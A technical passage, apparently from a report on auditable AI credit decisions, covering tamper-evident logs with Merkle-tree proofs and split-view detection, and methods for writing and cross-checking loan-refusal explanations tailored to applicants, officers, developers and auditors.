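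The root should always come with the number of entries. When a row had an odd number of hashes, older versions of NovaFabric repeated the last one, so a log with entries a, b and c had the same root as one with entries a, b, c and c. An auditor with only the root couldn't tell which log it came from. From here on, "head" means the root and the number of entries, signed by the lender.

### Showing that a log has only grown

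An inclusion proof covers one entry at one moment. A consistency proof lets the auditor confirm that the lender hasn't removed or rewritten anything since an earlier head, without having to read the log.

Suppose the auditor kept the head from when the log had six entries. The root was then the hash of H1234 and H56. The lender now has eight entries and gives the auditor H1234, H56 and H78. The auditor hashes H1234 with H56, which must give the old root. The auditor then hashes H56 with H78 to get H5678, and H1234 with H5678, which must give the new root. Both calculations use the same H1234 and H56, so if both roots match, the first six entries haven't changed. For n entries the proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 21 for a million entries.

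An auditor entitled to the whole log can recompute the root. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that this takes between 1.2 and 2 seconds per million entries, so a lender could run the full check every night. The project had earlier claimed to verify a million entries in under 200 milliseconds, but this proved false and the claim was withdrawn.

### Split views and receipts

Each of these proofs is checked against a particular head, so a dishonest lender can create a split view by keeping two logs, each with its own head. It can show the applicant a log with the genuine attributions and the regulator one in which account age and the missed payment are swapped. Both logs are complete and correctly signed, and both can grow without breaking a consistency proof. The applicant's letter mentions only debt, so it is the same in both logs, and either can provide a valid proof that it contains the letter.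 Neither the applicant nor the regulator can detect the split view alone.

Certificate Transparency is the best model for protecting the record against alteration. It protects the certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the real website. If a certification authority gives a criminal a certificate for a bank's website, the bank may never find out. Authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed receipt promising to add the certificate within a fixed time. Organisations called monitors check every new entry for certificates that the website's owner didn't expect. Anyone with a receipt can later request an inclusion proof, which shows that the certificate is in the log. If the log can't supply one, the receipt is evidence that the certificate wasn't added as promised.

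The lender could attach a similar receipt to each role version. It would contain the hash of the text, its position in the log, and the current head. Suppose the applicant's receipt has a head for six entries, and the regulator has a different head for the same number. The lender has signed both, so they prove that it keeps two logs. If the heads cover different numbers of entries, the regulator can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the lender can't produce if they come from different logs.

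The lender also can't merge the two logs later without being detected. It must keep showing the first log to everyone who has seen a head from it, because no consistency proof can connect that log to the second. A single comparison can expose the split years later, so it makes sense to give receipts to officers and developers as well as applicants. The lender can't know who will keep a receipt and show it to somebody.

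Somebody has to compare the heads, but Certificate Transparency doesn't define how to exchange them. Laurie and colleagues call this exchange "gossip" and describe it as an active area of research. Without it, they write, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Another solution is to have independent witnesses sign every head, so that an auditor can reject any head without their signatures. NovaFabric has an experimental version of this. For loans, a regulator or consumer organisation could be the witness and publish each head on its website, where an applicant could look up the one on her receipt.

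The scheme is weaker for loans than for certificates, for two reasons. Certificates are public, so monitors can read all of them, but a log of loan refusals has to stay private, so outsiders see only the heads. Browsers can also reject a certificate that has no receipt, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to log everything. An applicant can't reject a refusal letter in the same way, but a regulator could create some of the same pressure by treating a letter without a receipt as if the lender had never sent it.

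### Four recent designs

Four designs from 2026 apply these methods to AI systems. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2, which logs the decisions of a program that checks requests to an AI system against a policy. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a gateway that lets an AI agent act only within a signed authorisation. NovaFabric seals the whole record of an agent's run. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) is the closest to our subject because its design logs credit decisions together with explanations.

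| Design | What the log commits to | What the author measured | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 (Beshane) | Each policy decision, the exact policy, and a hash of the request | About 242 records a second with a disk write for each, 27,193 without | Split views, return to an older copy of the log, records dropped before sealing |
| Mandato (Racioppi) | Each action allowed or refused, and the authorisation applied | Nothing yet; the paper has an evaluation plan | Records dropped before the next timestamp |
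| NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili) | The files recorded during one agent run | Detection of three kinds of tampering, all successful | Events the software never captured, false records signed with a genuine key |
| Decision-evidence packets (Kareem and Çeliktaş) | Inputs, prediction, attributions, narrative and causal diagram | 4,120 packets a second with 32 workers | Dishonest issuers, wrong causal diagrams |

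Beshane's main concern is when a system may truthfully report that evidence exists. If the software issues a receipt while the record is still only in memory, a power cut can destroy the record and leave the receipt. Every signed receipt in RuntimeGuard-AI V2 therefore has a field showing whether the write to disk had finished. Waiting for the disk raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds in a test on one computer. That might matter for a busy chatbot, but not for a lender whose applicants wait seventeen minutes for a letter. At 242 records a second, the lender could log more than 20 million a day.

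A decision-evidence packet puts the attributions and the narrative under one signature, so changing either breaks the signature. If the lender stored them separately, it could keep the original attributions and later replace the narrative with one that sounded better. The packet also contains the hash of a causal diagram showing which routes from, say, gender to the decision the lender considers acceptable. The lender has to publish the diagram in advance, so it can't choose a convenient one after someone complains. Each packet has one narrative, so our lender would need to extend the format to hold all four role versions.

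Kareem and Çeliktaş combine hashes in groups of 32 instead of pairs. For 10,000 packets in a plain hash tree, this makes proofs about five times larger, although they present the proofs as unusually small. They write that an auditor checking one packet downloads about three hashes, but three is the number of levels in the tree. To compute the hash of a full group, the auditor needs the other 31 hashes in it. The top group has only ten members, so a typical proof takes 31 + 31 + 9 = 71 hashes, or 2,272 bytes. A tree of pairs would need 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. An auditor can still download two kilobytes without trouble.

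The paper's speed figures are also puzzling. One thread builds 10,000 packets in 122 milliseconds, or about 82,000 a second, yet 32 workers together manage 4,120 a second, which the paper calls an increase. Perhaps only the second figure includes signing or storage. Either speed would be ample for a lender.

Mandato has no results, but its plan for timestamps is useful. The log would get them from providers that the EU recognises as "qualified", and EU law presumes that data with such a timestamp is intact. In a dispute, the other side would then have to show that somebody had tampered with the log. Racioppi describes this as a target rather than an existing feature.

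### Keeping proof without keeping the data

The lender must eventually erase the applicant's income and debts, but if it erased an entry and its hash from the tree, it could no longer recompute the root. It can instead log a commitment, a short value that fixes the data without revealing it, and keep the data somewhere else.

The simplest commitment is a hash of the data, but this is unsafe when there are few possible values. The missed payment is either there or not, so anyone who has the hash can hash both answers and see which one matches. Beshane warns that hashes don't make such fields confidential. Inclusion proofs have the same problem, because the proof for entry 7 contains H8, the hash of another applicant's record.

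The remedy is to add a long random number, often called a salt, before hashing:

commitment = H(salt ‖ data)

Nobody can test guesses about the data against the hash without the salt. To prove what the data was, the lender reveals the data and the salt, and the auditor recomputes the hash. The lender can't produce different data that matches the hash. When the retention period ends, the lender deletes the data and the salt but leaves the hash in the tree, so proofs for other records still work. The lender should put the salt for the letter on the applicant's receipt, so that she can prove what the letter contained even after the lender has erased its copy.

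Mandato uses hash commitments for sensitive values, so an operator can disclose one value later without keeping all of them in the log. When operators delete old records, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lets them either keep the roots and inclusion proofs or openly accept a date before which nobody can check that the set of records is intact.

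After a record is deleted, its commitment can only be used to check a copy that somebody still has. Salting doesn't settle the legal question of whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data.

### What an intact log can hide

A log can't protect an entry that never reached it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reported this problem in an evaluation of an early version of NovaFabric, published a month before the report on the current version. The software appeared to work, but its records of network calls, file events and human approvals were empty in every real run. In another test, the server confirmed 41,774 uploads although its database had no tables and it had written no rows. A signature can be valid even when the record it signs is incomplete. If approvals went missing from our lender's log in this way, an auditor might conclude that officer 27 never reviewed the letter.

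Numbering the entries reveals gaps in the log, but not decisions the lender left out before assigning numbers. To find those, the auditor needs a count from another source, such as the number of refusal letters the lender posted or the number of credit checks it requested from a credit bureau. If the bureau received 5,000 requests from the lender in March and the log has 4,800 decisions for that month, the lender needs to explain the difference of 200.

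Entries at the end of the log are easier to remove than those in the middle. If the lender deletes entries 7 and 8, the first six still form a valid log and match the head from when the log had only six entries. Negi and Beshane (2026) acknowledge that the hash chain in *PerceptFence*, their privacy filter for AI assistants that watch a shared screen, can't detect this. Only someone who has the later head can detect it. A lender that publishes a head every midnight could therefore log a letter in the morning and remove it at noon without contradicting anything it has published, unless the recipient already has a receipt. Racioppi suggests publishing heads more often and having a second party sign them.

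None of this helps if the entry was false when it was logged. The employee could have swapped the figures for account age and the missed payment a minute before the lender logged the evidence record, and the tree would then preserve the swapped figures. Crosby and Wallach promise only that if the log's keeper turns dishonest, later tampering with events from before that point will be detectable, and they note that auditors don't know when that point was. Seyedkazemi Ardebili likewise accepts that someone with a signing key can seal a false record and that checking the seal later won't reveal that the record is false.

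The log may also preserve an explanation that is wrong about the model, such as a letter that blames debts for a refusal based on postcode. Kareem and Çeliktaş show how large such an error can be, using simulated credit decisions that discriminated directly by gender. They measured how often changing a person's gender, through the forbidden routes alone, would change the decision. The estimate was 43% with a correct causal diagram but 1.2% when they left out the direct link, although the decisions were the same. A lender that published the second diagram could sign and log every packet correctly, and an auditor who checked only the hashes would find nothing wrong.

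## Writing versions for different roles from one evidence record

The lender's log holds four versions of one refusal. Hashes can show that nobody has changed them since, but whether they agreed to begin with depends on how the lender wrote them. It could have sent the application to a language model four times, asking for an explanation for a different role each time. Or it could have fixed the decision and the evidence in one record and let the model choose only the wording for each role.

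Generating each explanation directly from the application is easier to set up, since it needs only four prompts. But the model can pick different reasons each time, and if it also makes the decision, it can reach a different decision.

### Why the decision has to come first

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models choices between gambles, such as a guaranteed $3,500 or an 80% chance of $5,000. The prompts asked for the choice alone, the choice with a one-sentence explanation, or the choice with a brief mathematical explanation. Many models chose differently between the same gambles depending on the kind of explanation requested.

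The effect was larger in conversational models than in models trained for mathematical reasoning. Asking for one sentence moved most conversational models closer to the choices that maximise the average payoff, and asking for mathematics often moved them back. More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, barely changed, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think changed considerably when the prompt asked for mathematics. The researchers didn't separate the effect of explaining before choosing from that of explaining afterwards. They also tested gambles rather than loans, but their prompts differed in much the same way as a sentence for the applicant and a calculation for the developer.

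In a similar study of lending, *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) gave GPT-5 real US mortgage applications from 2024 with two different prompts. Both prompts asked for a decision, one with a note to the loan officer and the other with a friendly note to the applicant. GPT-5 matched the real lender's decision in 63.9% of cases with the officer's prompt and 67.9% with the applicant's. The applications were the same, so GPT-5 must have decided at least 4% of them differently. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the model picked its words partly at random. XGBoost, a conventional program for tabular data, matched 87.5% of the lender's decisions, and its predictions don't depend on who will read the explanation.

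Cheng and colleagues also built LEXMA, a system designed to keep the decision stable inside a single language model. One set of added weights, trained to make correct decisions, is active for both audiences. A second set, trained with rewards for plain, polite language, changes the tone of messages to applicants. The researchers conclude that the tone training doesn't materially alter the decisions, since accuracy on the applicants' prompt fell only from 84.0% to 82.5%.

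Their other figures suggest otherwise. After the tone training, LEXMA approved 96.7% of the applications that lenders had approved, up from 88.9%, but the share of its approvals that were correct fell from 89.8% to 83.0%. If lenders had approved three quarters of the test applications, as they had in the full dataset, LEXMA's approval rate must have risen from about 74% to 87%. The version for loan officers still approved about 74%. So for at least 13 in every 100 applications, the applicant's message would announce an approval while the officer's note recommended a refusal.

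This is probably because LEXMA writes the explanation before it decides, so training it to write kinder letters can also make its decisions more lenient. That can't happen in the invented case, because loan-score 3.1 made the decision at 10:14 and the language model that wrote the letter was given the refusal as a fixed input. A lender whose language model makes the decisions should request each decision once, store it, and only then request the wording for each role.

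### XstrAI, step by step

Musicco and colleagues built XstrAI, a system that works from a fixed record in this way. It explains predictions of diabetes and stroke to patients, clinicians and data scientists, using three agents, which are language models with separate instructions.

1. Software puts the case into an ExplanationCard, which contains the prediction, the input values, the SHAP attributions, the meaning of each feature, and limits on what the text may claim. No agent can change the card, and all three versions start from the same one.
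2. A planning agent, the Framer, reads the card and plans the text for one role, including the order of the features, the tone and any warnings.
3. A writing agent, the Narrator, turns the card and the plan into a text. The card determines what it may claim, and the plan determines how to put it.
4. A reviewing agent, the Reviewer, checks the text against the card and the plan. It gives a score from 1 to 5 and either accepts the text or sends it back with instructions to the planner, the writer or both.
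5. The process stops when the reviewer accepts the text or after two revisions, so each version has at most three drafts.

XstrAI stores the card, plans, drafts, reviews and revision decisions. This trace would supply most of the provenance fields our lender needs for a role version. The lender would still have to record who received the text and set a rule for a letter that fails all three times, such as passing it to an officer.

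The reviewer caught the reversed signs for hypertension and gender in the stroke explanation. They were reversed because the writer had listed all the main features under one heading, as reasons the model predicted a stroke. The reviewer gave the text 2 out of 5 and sent it back to the writer, but left the plan unchanged. A loan letter could mislead in the same way even if every sentence in it were true. Listing the applicant's debts, account age, income and missed payment under the heading "Why we refused your application" would wrongly present her income as a reason for the refusal.

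Musicco and colleagues used language models from two families, Qwen for planning and writing and Gemma for reviewing, because a model may rate text from its own family more highly. Using two families also makes the writer and reviewer less likely to miss the same errors, though they still could.

### Measuring agreement with the record

To find out how closely a text follows the record, researchers extract three things for each feature and compare them with the record. Value agreement is the share of features whose stated value is correct. Sign agreement is the share for which the text gives the right direction of influence, and rank agreement is the share that the text puts in the right order of importance. In each case

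agreement = (number of features that match the record) / (number of features checked)

Suppose a draft letter to our applicant says, "The main reason was a recent missed payment, followed by your debts and the age of your account. Your income counted in your favour." All four directions are right, so sign agreement is 4/4. The attributions in the record, from largest to smallest in magnitude, are debt ratio, account age, income and missed payment. The draft puts the missed payment first instead of last, which pushes each of the others down one place, so rank agreement is 0/4. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* points out that one misplaced feature normally counts as at least two rank errors, so a low rank score can come from a single mistake.

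The draft letter gives no values, and researchers disagree about how to score that. *An Agentic Approach* counts a missing value as correct when the text describes the feature only in words such as "many". Musicco and colleagues report a score of zero for texts that leave the values out. The same letter could therefore score 1 under the first convention and 0 under the second, so an auditor shouldn't compare scores without knowing which convention applies.

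Musicco and colleagues used two automatic methods to read the text. One uses fixed rules to find feature names, then searches the nearby words for numbers and for phrases such as "raises" or "lowers". The other uses a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, which can also recognise a direction that the text only implies. The rule-based method gives the same answer every time and is easy to inspect, but it misses a lot. For Explingo, another system in the comparison, measured sign agreement was 0.075 with the rules and 0.999 with the language model.

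Language-model readers also make mistakes, though an earlier test was encouraging. In *How good is my story?* (2024), the researchers shuffled the SHAP values among the features before a language model wrote the explanations. Their reader found rank or sign errors in every resulting text. It also flagged eight of 60 texts written from unshuffled SHAP values, and seven of those eight contained real mistakes or wording too ambiguous to settle.

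The table shows XstrAI's agreement scores, averaged over the diabetes and stroke data. The first figure in each cell comes from the rules and the second from the language model.

| Version for | Value agreement | Sign agreement | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.979 / 1.000 | 0.897 / 0.989 |
| Data scientists | 0.995 / 0.994 | 0.892 / 1.000 | 0.953 / 0.988 |
| Patients | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.376 / 0.698 | 0.773 / 0.789 |

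The texts for clinicians and data scientists stayed close to the record, but those for patients departed from it on all three measures, even though all of them were based on the same cards.

### Which departures were intended

Musicco and colleagues designed the patient texts to leave out raw values, so XstrAI's score of zero means it followed its instructions. A single prompt that only named the patient as the reader was less reliable. With that prompt, Qwen's texts scored between 0.650 and 0.782 on values, and Gemma's scored 0.972.

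XstrAI also reorders features intentionally in its patient texts, giving priority to those the patient can influence, such as body mass index, over those nobody can change, such as age. The features patients can influence moved up by 0.622 places on average, and the others moved down by 0.305. In the versions for clinicians and data scientists, neither kind moved by more than about 0.01 places on average.

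This reordering would be risky in a loan letter. Suppose the figures for debt ratio and account age were swapped, so that account age contributed −0.90 and debt ratio only −0.35. A letter that listed debt first, because the applicant can pay it off, would lead her to work on the wrong problem. Resetting the debt ratio would raise her score only from −0.80 to −0.45, and the lender would refuse her again. US lenders must also give the actual reasons for a refusal. A safer letter would have two parts, one giving the reasons in their true order and the other explaining what she can change and whether that would be enough.

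The lower sign agreement is harder to explain. Musicco and colleagues don't describe it as intended, and it seems unintended, since XstrAI's reviewer has to check that each text preserves the direction of every attribution. Plain language doesn't seem to be the cause, because the language-model reader found sign agreement of 0.99 for both Qwen and Gemma when they wrote for patients from a single prompt.

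A score of 0.698 could mean that the texts often gave no direction for a feature, as in "the model also looked at your blood pressure", or that they gave the wrong one. A wrong direction would tell a patient something false, but the score doesn't distinguish it from an omission, so it can't show how serious the problem is. Van den Bulck and colleagues warn that language models may reverse signs that seem counterintuitive. The stroke case fits, because most people would expect hypertension to raise the predicted risk, not lower it.

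The lender should therefore count correct, reversed and missing signs separately, and also count statements about things that aren't in the record. In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, the prediction models never used protected attributes such as gender, so these had no SHAP values, and any mention of them in an explanation came from the language model alone. A check that only covers the features in the record would miss these mentions.

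The role profile should also state, before anyone writes the text, which departures from the evidence record the lender intends. Otherwise the lender can later tell an auditor that any error was a deliberate adaptation. For the applicant's letter, the profile might allow the writer to omit values and minor features but not to reverse a sign or change the main reason.

Readers' opinions are a poor substitute for these checks. In the study by Musicco and colleagues, three other language models ranked the patient texts and preferred XstrAI's to Qwen's single-prompt texts in about 84% of comparisons, although the single-prompt texts had kept almost all their signs. XstrAI's patient texts did sound more suitable. When the researchers compared the sentences with published medical writing for each audience, 79% of XstrAI's patient texts on stroke and 99% of those on diabetes were closest to material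 written for patients, compared with 1% to 27% of the single-prompt texts.

Musicco and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, five for each role, who each read six texts. The "patients" were people without medical or technical training. On average, they rated their understanding of which factors had influenced the prediction at 4.2 out of 5, but their trust at only 3.0. Clinicians gave 4.7 and 4.1. With five people in each group, these averages are only a rough indication, and the researchers call the survey preliminary. It also measured whether people felt they understood, and they could feel that way about a wrong explanation, because someone who has only the text can't tell that a sign in it is reversed.

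### Shared evidence and private evidence

Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, describe the same design as a general pattern, which they call "shared evidence with audience-specific views". Each view should show where it simplifies and direct the reader to the supporting material or to someone who can explain it. When the evidence changes, somebody has to review every view that depends on it. They worked through two hypothetical cases, one about an energy technology and one about a public investment, but haven't tested the pattern with real users.

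Suppose a credit bureau corrects the applicant's debt figure in April. The lender shouldn't edit the March evidence record, because that would destroy the evidence of what it relied on when it refused her. It should create a new record and use the provenance graph to find every text based on the old one. If it corrects only the letter, the officer may still defend the old figure to her in person.

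In the investment case, Zhu and colleagues imagine that the public explanation leaves out an uncertainty that the technical one mentions. Both draw on the same stored evidence, so sharing it doesn't prevent the omission. They recommend naming a person who compares the two and corrects or withdraws the misleading one. For the lender, this could happen if the developer's version noted that the software had filled in a default account age, while the applicant's letter presented the age as a fact. She is the one person who would know that it was wrong. (Comparing versions with each other is a subject of its own, which the next section takes up.)

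The pattern also has to protect privacy while letting readers confirm that their explanations rest on the same facts. If the lender shows everyone all the evidence, it exposes information that some readers have no right to see, but readers who see only the part for their own role can't confirm that the facts match. Suppose the applicant's debt ratio includes a loan she took out jointly with a former partner, and the record contains the partner's repayment history. The officer may need that history, but the lender can't simply send it to the applicant.

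Zhu and colleagues ask that each view disclose what its reader can't inspect, though this doesn't remove the conflict. The letter could state that part of the debt figure comes from a joint loan and that the lender is withholding information about the other borrower. If the letter gave only the total, she would have no reason to question it. With the disclosure, she would know what to question and could ask a regulator with access to the full record to check it.

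### Errors that every version inherits

Versions written from the same record all inherit its errors. If the employee's swapped figures are in the record when the writing starts, the staff note will put the missed payment ahead of account age, and the developer's version will repeat the swapped figures. All the versions can still agree perfectly with the record on value, sign and rank, because these scores compare the text with the record, not with the model.

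In *How good is my story?*, a language model wrote explanations from tables of shuffled SHAP values, and the researchers could detect the errors because they had kept the true values. An auditor with only the shuffled tables would have had nothing to compare them with. Musicco and colleagues plan to test how XstrAI behaves when the attributions it receives contain errors, but they haven't published results yet. Its reviewer is unlikely to catch these errors, since it checks the text against the card and treats the card as true.

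An honest mistake in the record spreads to every version, just as a lie would, but four accounts produced separately might have contradicted each other. Zhu and colleagues warn that a shared account can become the authorised interpretation, and suggest that adversarial scrutiny may need independent accounts with their own provenance. In the loan example, the auditor could ask a second team to compute the attributions from the stored inputs and model, using its own software and without seeing the lender's record. If that team found −0.35 for account age where the record has −0.20, the lender would have to explain the difference.

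## Comparing the versions given to different roles

Anyone comparing the letter with the staff note would notice if the applicant's income differed between them. But a lender that refuses thousands of people a month can't have someone read every set of texts, so it needs a procedure that software can carry out, with people judging only the doubtful cases.

1. Split each version into single claims. For each claim, note the feature, its direction (for or against the applicant), its importance, any remedy, and how certain the wording is.
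2. Match claims about the same feature or remedy across versions.
3. Label each match as agreeing, omitted (only one version has the claim), reordered, weakened (one version is less certain) or contradictory.
4. Look up each difference in a table, written beforehand, of what the lender permits between those two roles.
5. Send everything the table doesn't permit to a person.

In the first step, the software should leave a field blank if the text doesn't give the information for it. The extractor in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* may leave the value field empty when the text gives no number. If the software guessed a direction for a feature that the letter only mentions, it could later report a contradiction between a real claim and its own guess.

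### The loan refusal, claim by claim

Suppose the lender had written fuller versions than the ones in its log.

- Applicant: "We refused your application mainly because your debts are high for your income. A recent missed payment and the age of your account also counted against you, while your income counted in your favour. With a debt ratio at our reference level and everything else the same, we would have approved it."
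- Officer: "Debt ratio weighs most against this applicant, followed by account age and a recent missed payment. A debt ratio at the reference level would probably have led to approval."
- Developer: "Score −0.80 against a threshold of 0: base +0.40, debt ratio −0.90, account age −0.35, income +0.25, recent missed payment −0.20. Resetting debt ratio gives +0.10, an approval."
- Auditor: "Debt ratio, account age, income and a recent missed payment all counted against the applicant, in that order. Resetting debt ratio alone gives +0.10 and an approval. The stored record has the remaining figures."

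The auditor's text is faulty, because it lists income among the reasons for the refusal.

All four versions give the debt ratio as the main reason, so all six pairs of versions match on that point. The table gives the labels for everything else. The software compares order only among features that both versions present as reasons for the refusal, so if one version leaves out income, the missed payment doesn't count as ranking higher in that version.

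| Pair | Account age and missed payment | Income | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant and officer | Reordered | Omitted by officer's text | Weakened in officer's text |
| Applicant and developer | Reordered | Agreeing | Agreeing |
| Applicant and auditor | Reordered | Contradictory | Agreeing |
| Officer and developer | Agreeing | Omitted by officer's text | Weakened in officer's text |
| Officer and auditor | Agreeing | Omitted by officer's text | Weakened in officer's text |
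| Developer and auditor | Agreeing | Contradictory | Agreeing |

The officer's text doesn't mention income, so it can't contradict the faulty text on that point. Someone who compared only those two versions would miss the error, which is a good reason to compare all six pairs.

Income counts in the applicant's favour in two versions and against her in the auditor's. The reviewer should check the evidence record, which lists +0.25 for income, and correct the auditor's text. A majority vote would also give the right answer here, but it is unreliable because texts by the same language model can share a mistake.

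### Which differences to permit

The lender's table might look like this:

| Pair | Permitted differences |
|---|---|
| Applicant and officer | A different order below the main reason. The officer's text may omit features that helped the applicant, but not a reason for refusal that the applicant's text gives. |
| Applicant and developer | A different order below the main reason. The applicant's text may omit figures. |
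| Applicant and auditor | A different order below the main reason. The applicant's text may omit figures. |
| Officer and developer | The officer's text may omit figures and features that helped the applicant. |
| Officer and auditor | The officer's text may omit figures and features that helped the applicant. |
| Developer and auditor | The auditor's text may point to the stored record for figures. |

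No pair may differ about a feature's direction, the main reason or whether a remedy would work.

There were eleven differences in the loan case. The lender's table permits the three reorderings and the three omissions, and the other five go to a human reviewer. Those five come from two faults, the auditor's treatment of income and the word "probably" in the officer's text, so the software should group them before anyone reads them. The reviewer should delete "probably" because the lender approves any score of zero or higher, and at the reference debt ratio the score would have been +0.10. An officer who read "probably" might tell the applicant that she could still have been refused after paying off her debts.

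The role profile for each version lists the omissions that the lender intends, but two omissions that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the applicant's profile allows her letter to leave out account age, and the officer's profile allows the staff note to leave out the missed payment. If she phones to dispute the missed payment, the officer will find nothing about it in the note. A table for pairs of roles can rule this out.

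Readers in different roles need different forms of explanation, as *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) also argues. That justifies leaving figures out of the applicant's letter, but not changing a fact. *Who's Asking?* (2025), a study of how language models answer factual questions from different people, similarly accepts that a model may adapt its phrasing and complexity to the person asking, but not the factual content of its answer. The lender's table is less strict because it allows omissions, so someone has to decide which ones are harmless.

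Some contradictions should stay in the record. If officer 27 thinks the debt figure is wrong and says so in the staff note, the software will report a contradiction with the letter. The reviewer should mark the claim as the officer's opinion and have someone check the figure. Editing the note to match the letter would destroy useful evidence. Zhu and colleagues also want explanations built on shared evidence to preserve disagreements.

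### Why one similarity score is not enough

It would be simpler to give each pair of texts a similarity score and investigate the low ones. A common score takes the number of different words that two texts share and divides it by the number of different words in the two texts together. Here are three sentences compared with "Your debts counted against you, and your income counted for you":

| Sentence | Relation to the original | Score |
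|---|---|---|
| "Your debts counted against you, and your income counted against you." | Contradictory | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| "Your debts counted against you." | Permitted omission | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| "Debt ratio weighs against this applicant, while income weighs in favour." | Agreeing | 2/16 = 0.13 |

The contradictory sentence gets the highest score and the one that fully agrees gets the lowest. If the lender investigated every score below 0.8, it would waste time on the two harmless sentences and miss the false one.

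A better score compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent the meaning of a text. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to test whether language models give different facts to different people. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics and repeated each request 100 times, using a different description of the person asking each time. The average similarity was 0.8555, and individual models ranged from 0.6719 to 0.9137.

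These scores are useful for ranking models, but they can't show that a particular letter agrees with the other versions. Two sentences that differ only in saying "for" or "against" are about the same thing in nearly the same words, so their embeddings are often close. Banyas and colleagues also measured how many named entities, such as people and places, the answers had in common, but the loan texts contain none. Their threshold is the average score, 0.8555, so whether a model passes depends partly on how the other 24 scored.

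### How often the software is wrong

The claim-by-claim method can introduce errors of its own. It needs an extractor to turn a text into claims, and it may also use an entailment model to classify whether one statement implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The applicant's letter could cause errors in both because it mentions income twice, first in "your debts are high for your income" and then as something in her favour. A crude extractor could treat the first phrase as a claim that her income counted against her, which could lead to a false report that the letter contradicts itself.

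No published study seems to directly compare the explanations given to different roles for the same decision, so there is no measured error rate for the whole procedure. Musicco and colleagues scored each version against the evidence. They also had three language models identify which text was for patients, clinicians or data scientists, and the models were right in all 208 cases. The versions were therefore easy to tell apart, but they could have been just as distinct if they had contradicted each other.

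Van den Bulck and colleagues tested an extractor on its own, checking 100 of its extractions by hand. They chose one from a company whose models had written none of the texts. The extractor read 94 texts perfectly. Of the six errors, three were in values and only one was in a sign. Each text was supposed to explain three features, so the error rate was 6% per text but only about 0.3% per sign. A lender that quotes an error rate should say which kind it means. At 6% per text, and assuming independent errors, the chance of misreading at least one of four role versions is 1 − 0.94⁴, or 22%.

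The researchers also rechecked the extractions behind every significant difference between groups. This removes false alarms, but it can't find errors the extractor missed.

*How good is my story?* reports that an extractor caught every text written from shuffled attributions, but shuffling usually makes several features wrong at once, and the extractor had to find only one of them. A single reversed income in an otherwise correct letter is harder to catch. In a separate test on 60 ordinary texts, the extractor wrongly flagged one of about 53 that had no errors, a false alarm rate of about 2%. With so few texts, the true rate could be as high as 10%.

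An extractor can also read one role's texts less accurately than another's, which distorts comparisons between roles. Musicco and colleagues had Qwen write for clinicians and for patients from a single prompt. Their rule-based extractor found the right direction for 94.7% of features in the clinicians' texts but only 33.7% in the patients' texts. A language model found 100% and 99.2% on the same texts. A hospital using only the rule-based extractor would have wrongly concluded that its patients were getting much worse explanations than its doctors, because the rules couldn't parse plain English.

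Developers usually test entailment models on general collections of human-labelled sentence pairs, and a good result there doesn't prove that a model works on refusal letters. The lender should build its own test from letters and notes that a person has checked. It can make copies of these, plant one error per copy in some, such as a reversed sign, a new main reason or a remedy that wouldn't work, and make only permitted changes to others. It should then report missed errors and false alarms separately for each pair of roles. If none of 150 harmless pairs sets off an alarm, the lender can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 2%.

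Even 2% is a lot when every decision has several pairs. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among six pairs is

1 − 0.98⁶ = 11.4%

The number of pairs for n versions is n(n − 1)/2, so it grows quickly if the lender adds a version in another language or a shorter one for text messages.

| Versions | Pairs | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.0% |
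| 4 | 6 | 11.4% |
| 6 | 15 | 26.1% |
| 8 | 28 | 43.2% |

In practice the errors won't be independent, because a misread letter affects every pair that includes it. The false alarms would then fall on fewer decisions, and a decision with four versions would have between a 2% and an 11.4% chance of at least one false alarm.

Suppose 10 refusals in 1,000 contain a real contradiction, and the software finds all 10 but also wrongly flags 11.4% of the rest. Reviewers would receive about 123 cases, 113 of them false alarms. After a week, a reviewer may well start dismissing the real contradictions too.

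The lender can reduce the load by first comparing each version with the evidence record. That takes four comparisons instead of six, lowers the chance of a false alarm to 7.8%, and identifies the faulty version. The lender must still compare the versions with each other for claims the record doesn't cover. For example, if the applicant's letter gives a three-month wait before reapplying and the staff note gives six months, checking each against the record won't reveal the conflict. An applicant's lawyer who has the staff note but not the record can also compare only the texts.

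### Live probes

The log contains one final text for each role, so it can't show whether two versions differ because of the role or by chance. To find out, an auditor can submit the same case to the live system many times under each role, changing nothing else.

Suppose the auditor requests 50 explanations of the loan refusal as the applicant and 50 as the officer, and nine of the applicant's texts wrongly give the missed payment as the main reason. If eight of the officer's texts make the same error, the system is unreliable but treats the two roles alike. If none of them do, the role probably matters. When the role has no effect and nine of the 100 texts contain the error, all nine would come from the same role only about three times in 1,000. With one text per role, the auditor couldn't have distinguished a general error from one that depends on the role.

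*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls this stability "consistency", meaning that identical inputs should always get the same explanation. An auditor should measure it before measuring differences between roles. Banyas and colleagues did this by running each model another 100 times with the same topic and the same description of the person asking, which gave them a baseline for judging the variation between people. In the mortgage study by Cheng and colleagues, such a baseline would have shown how much of the difference between GPT-5's decisions for officers and for applicants was due to chance.

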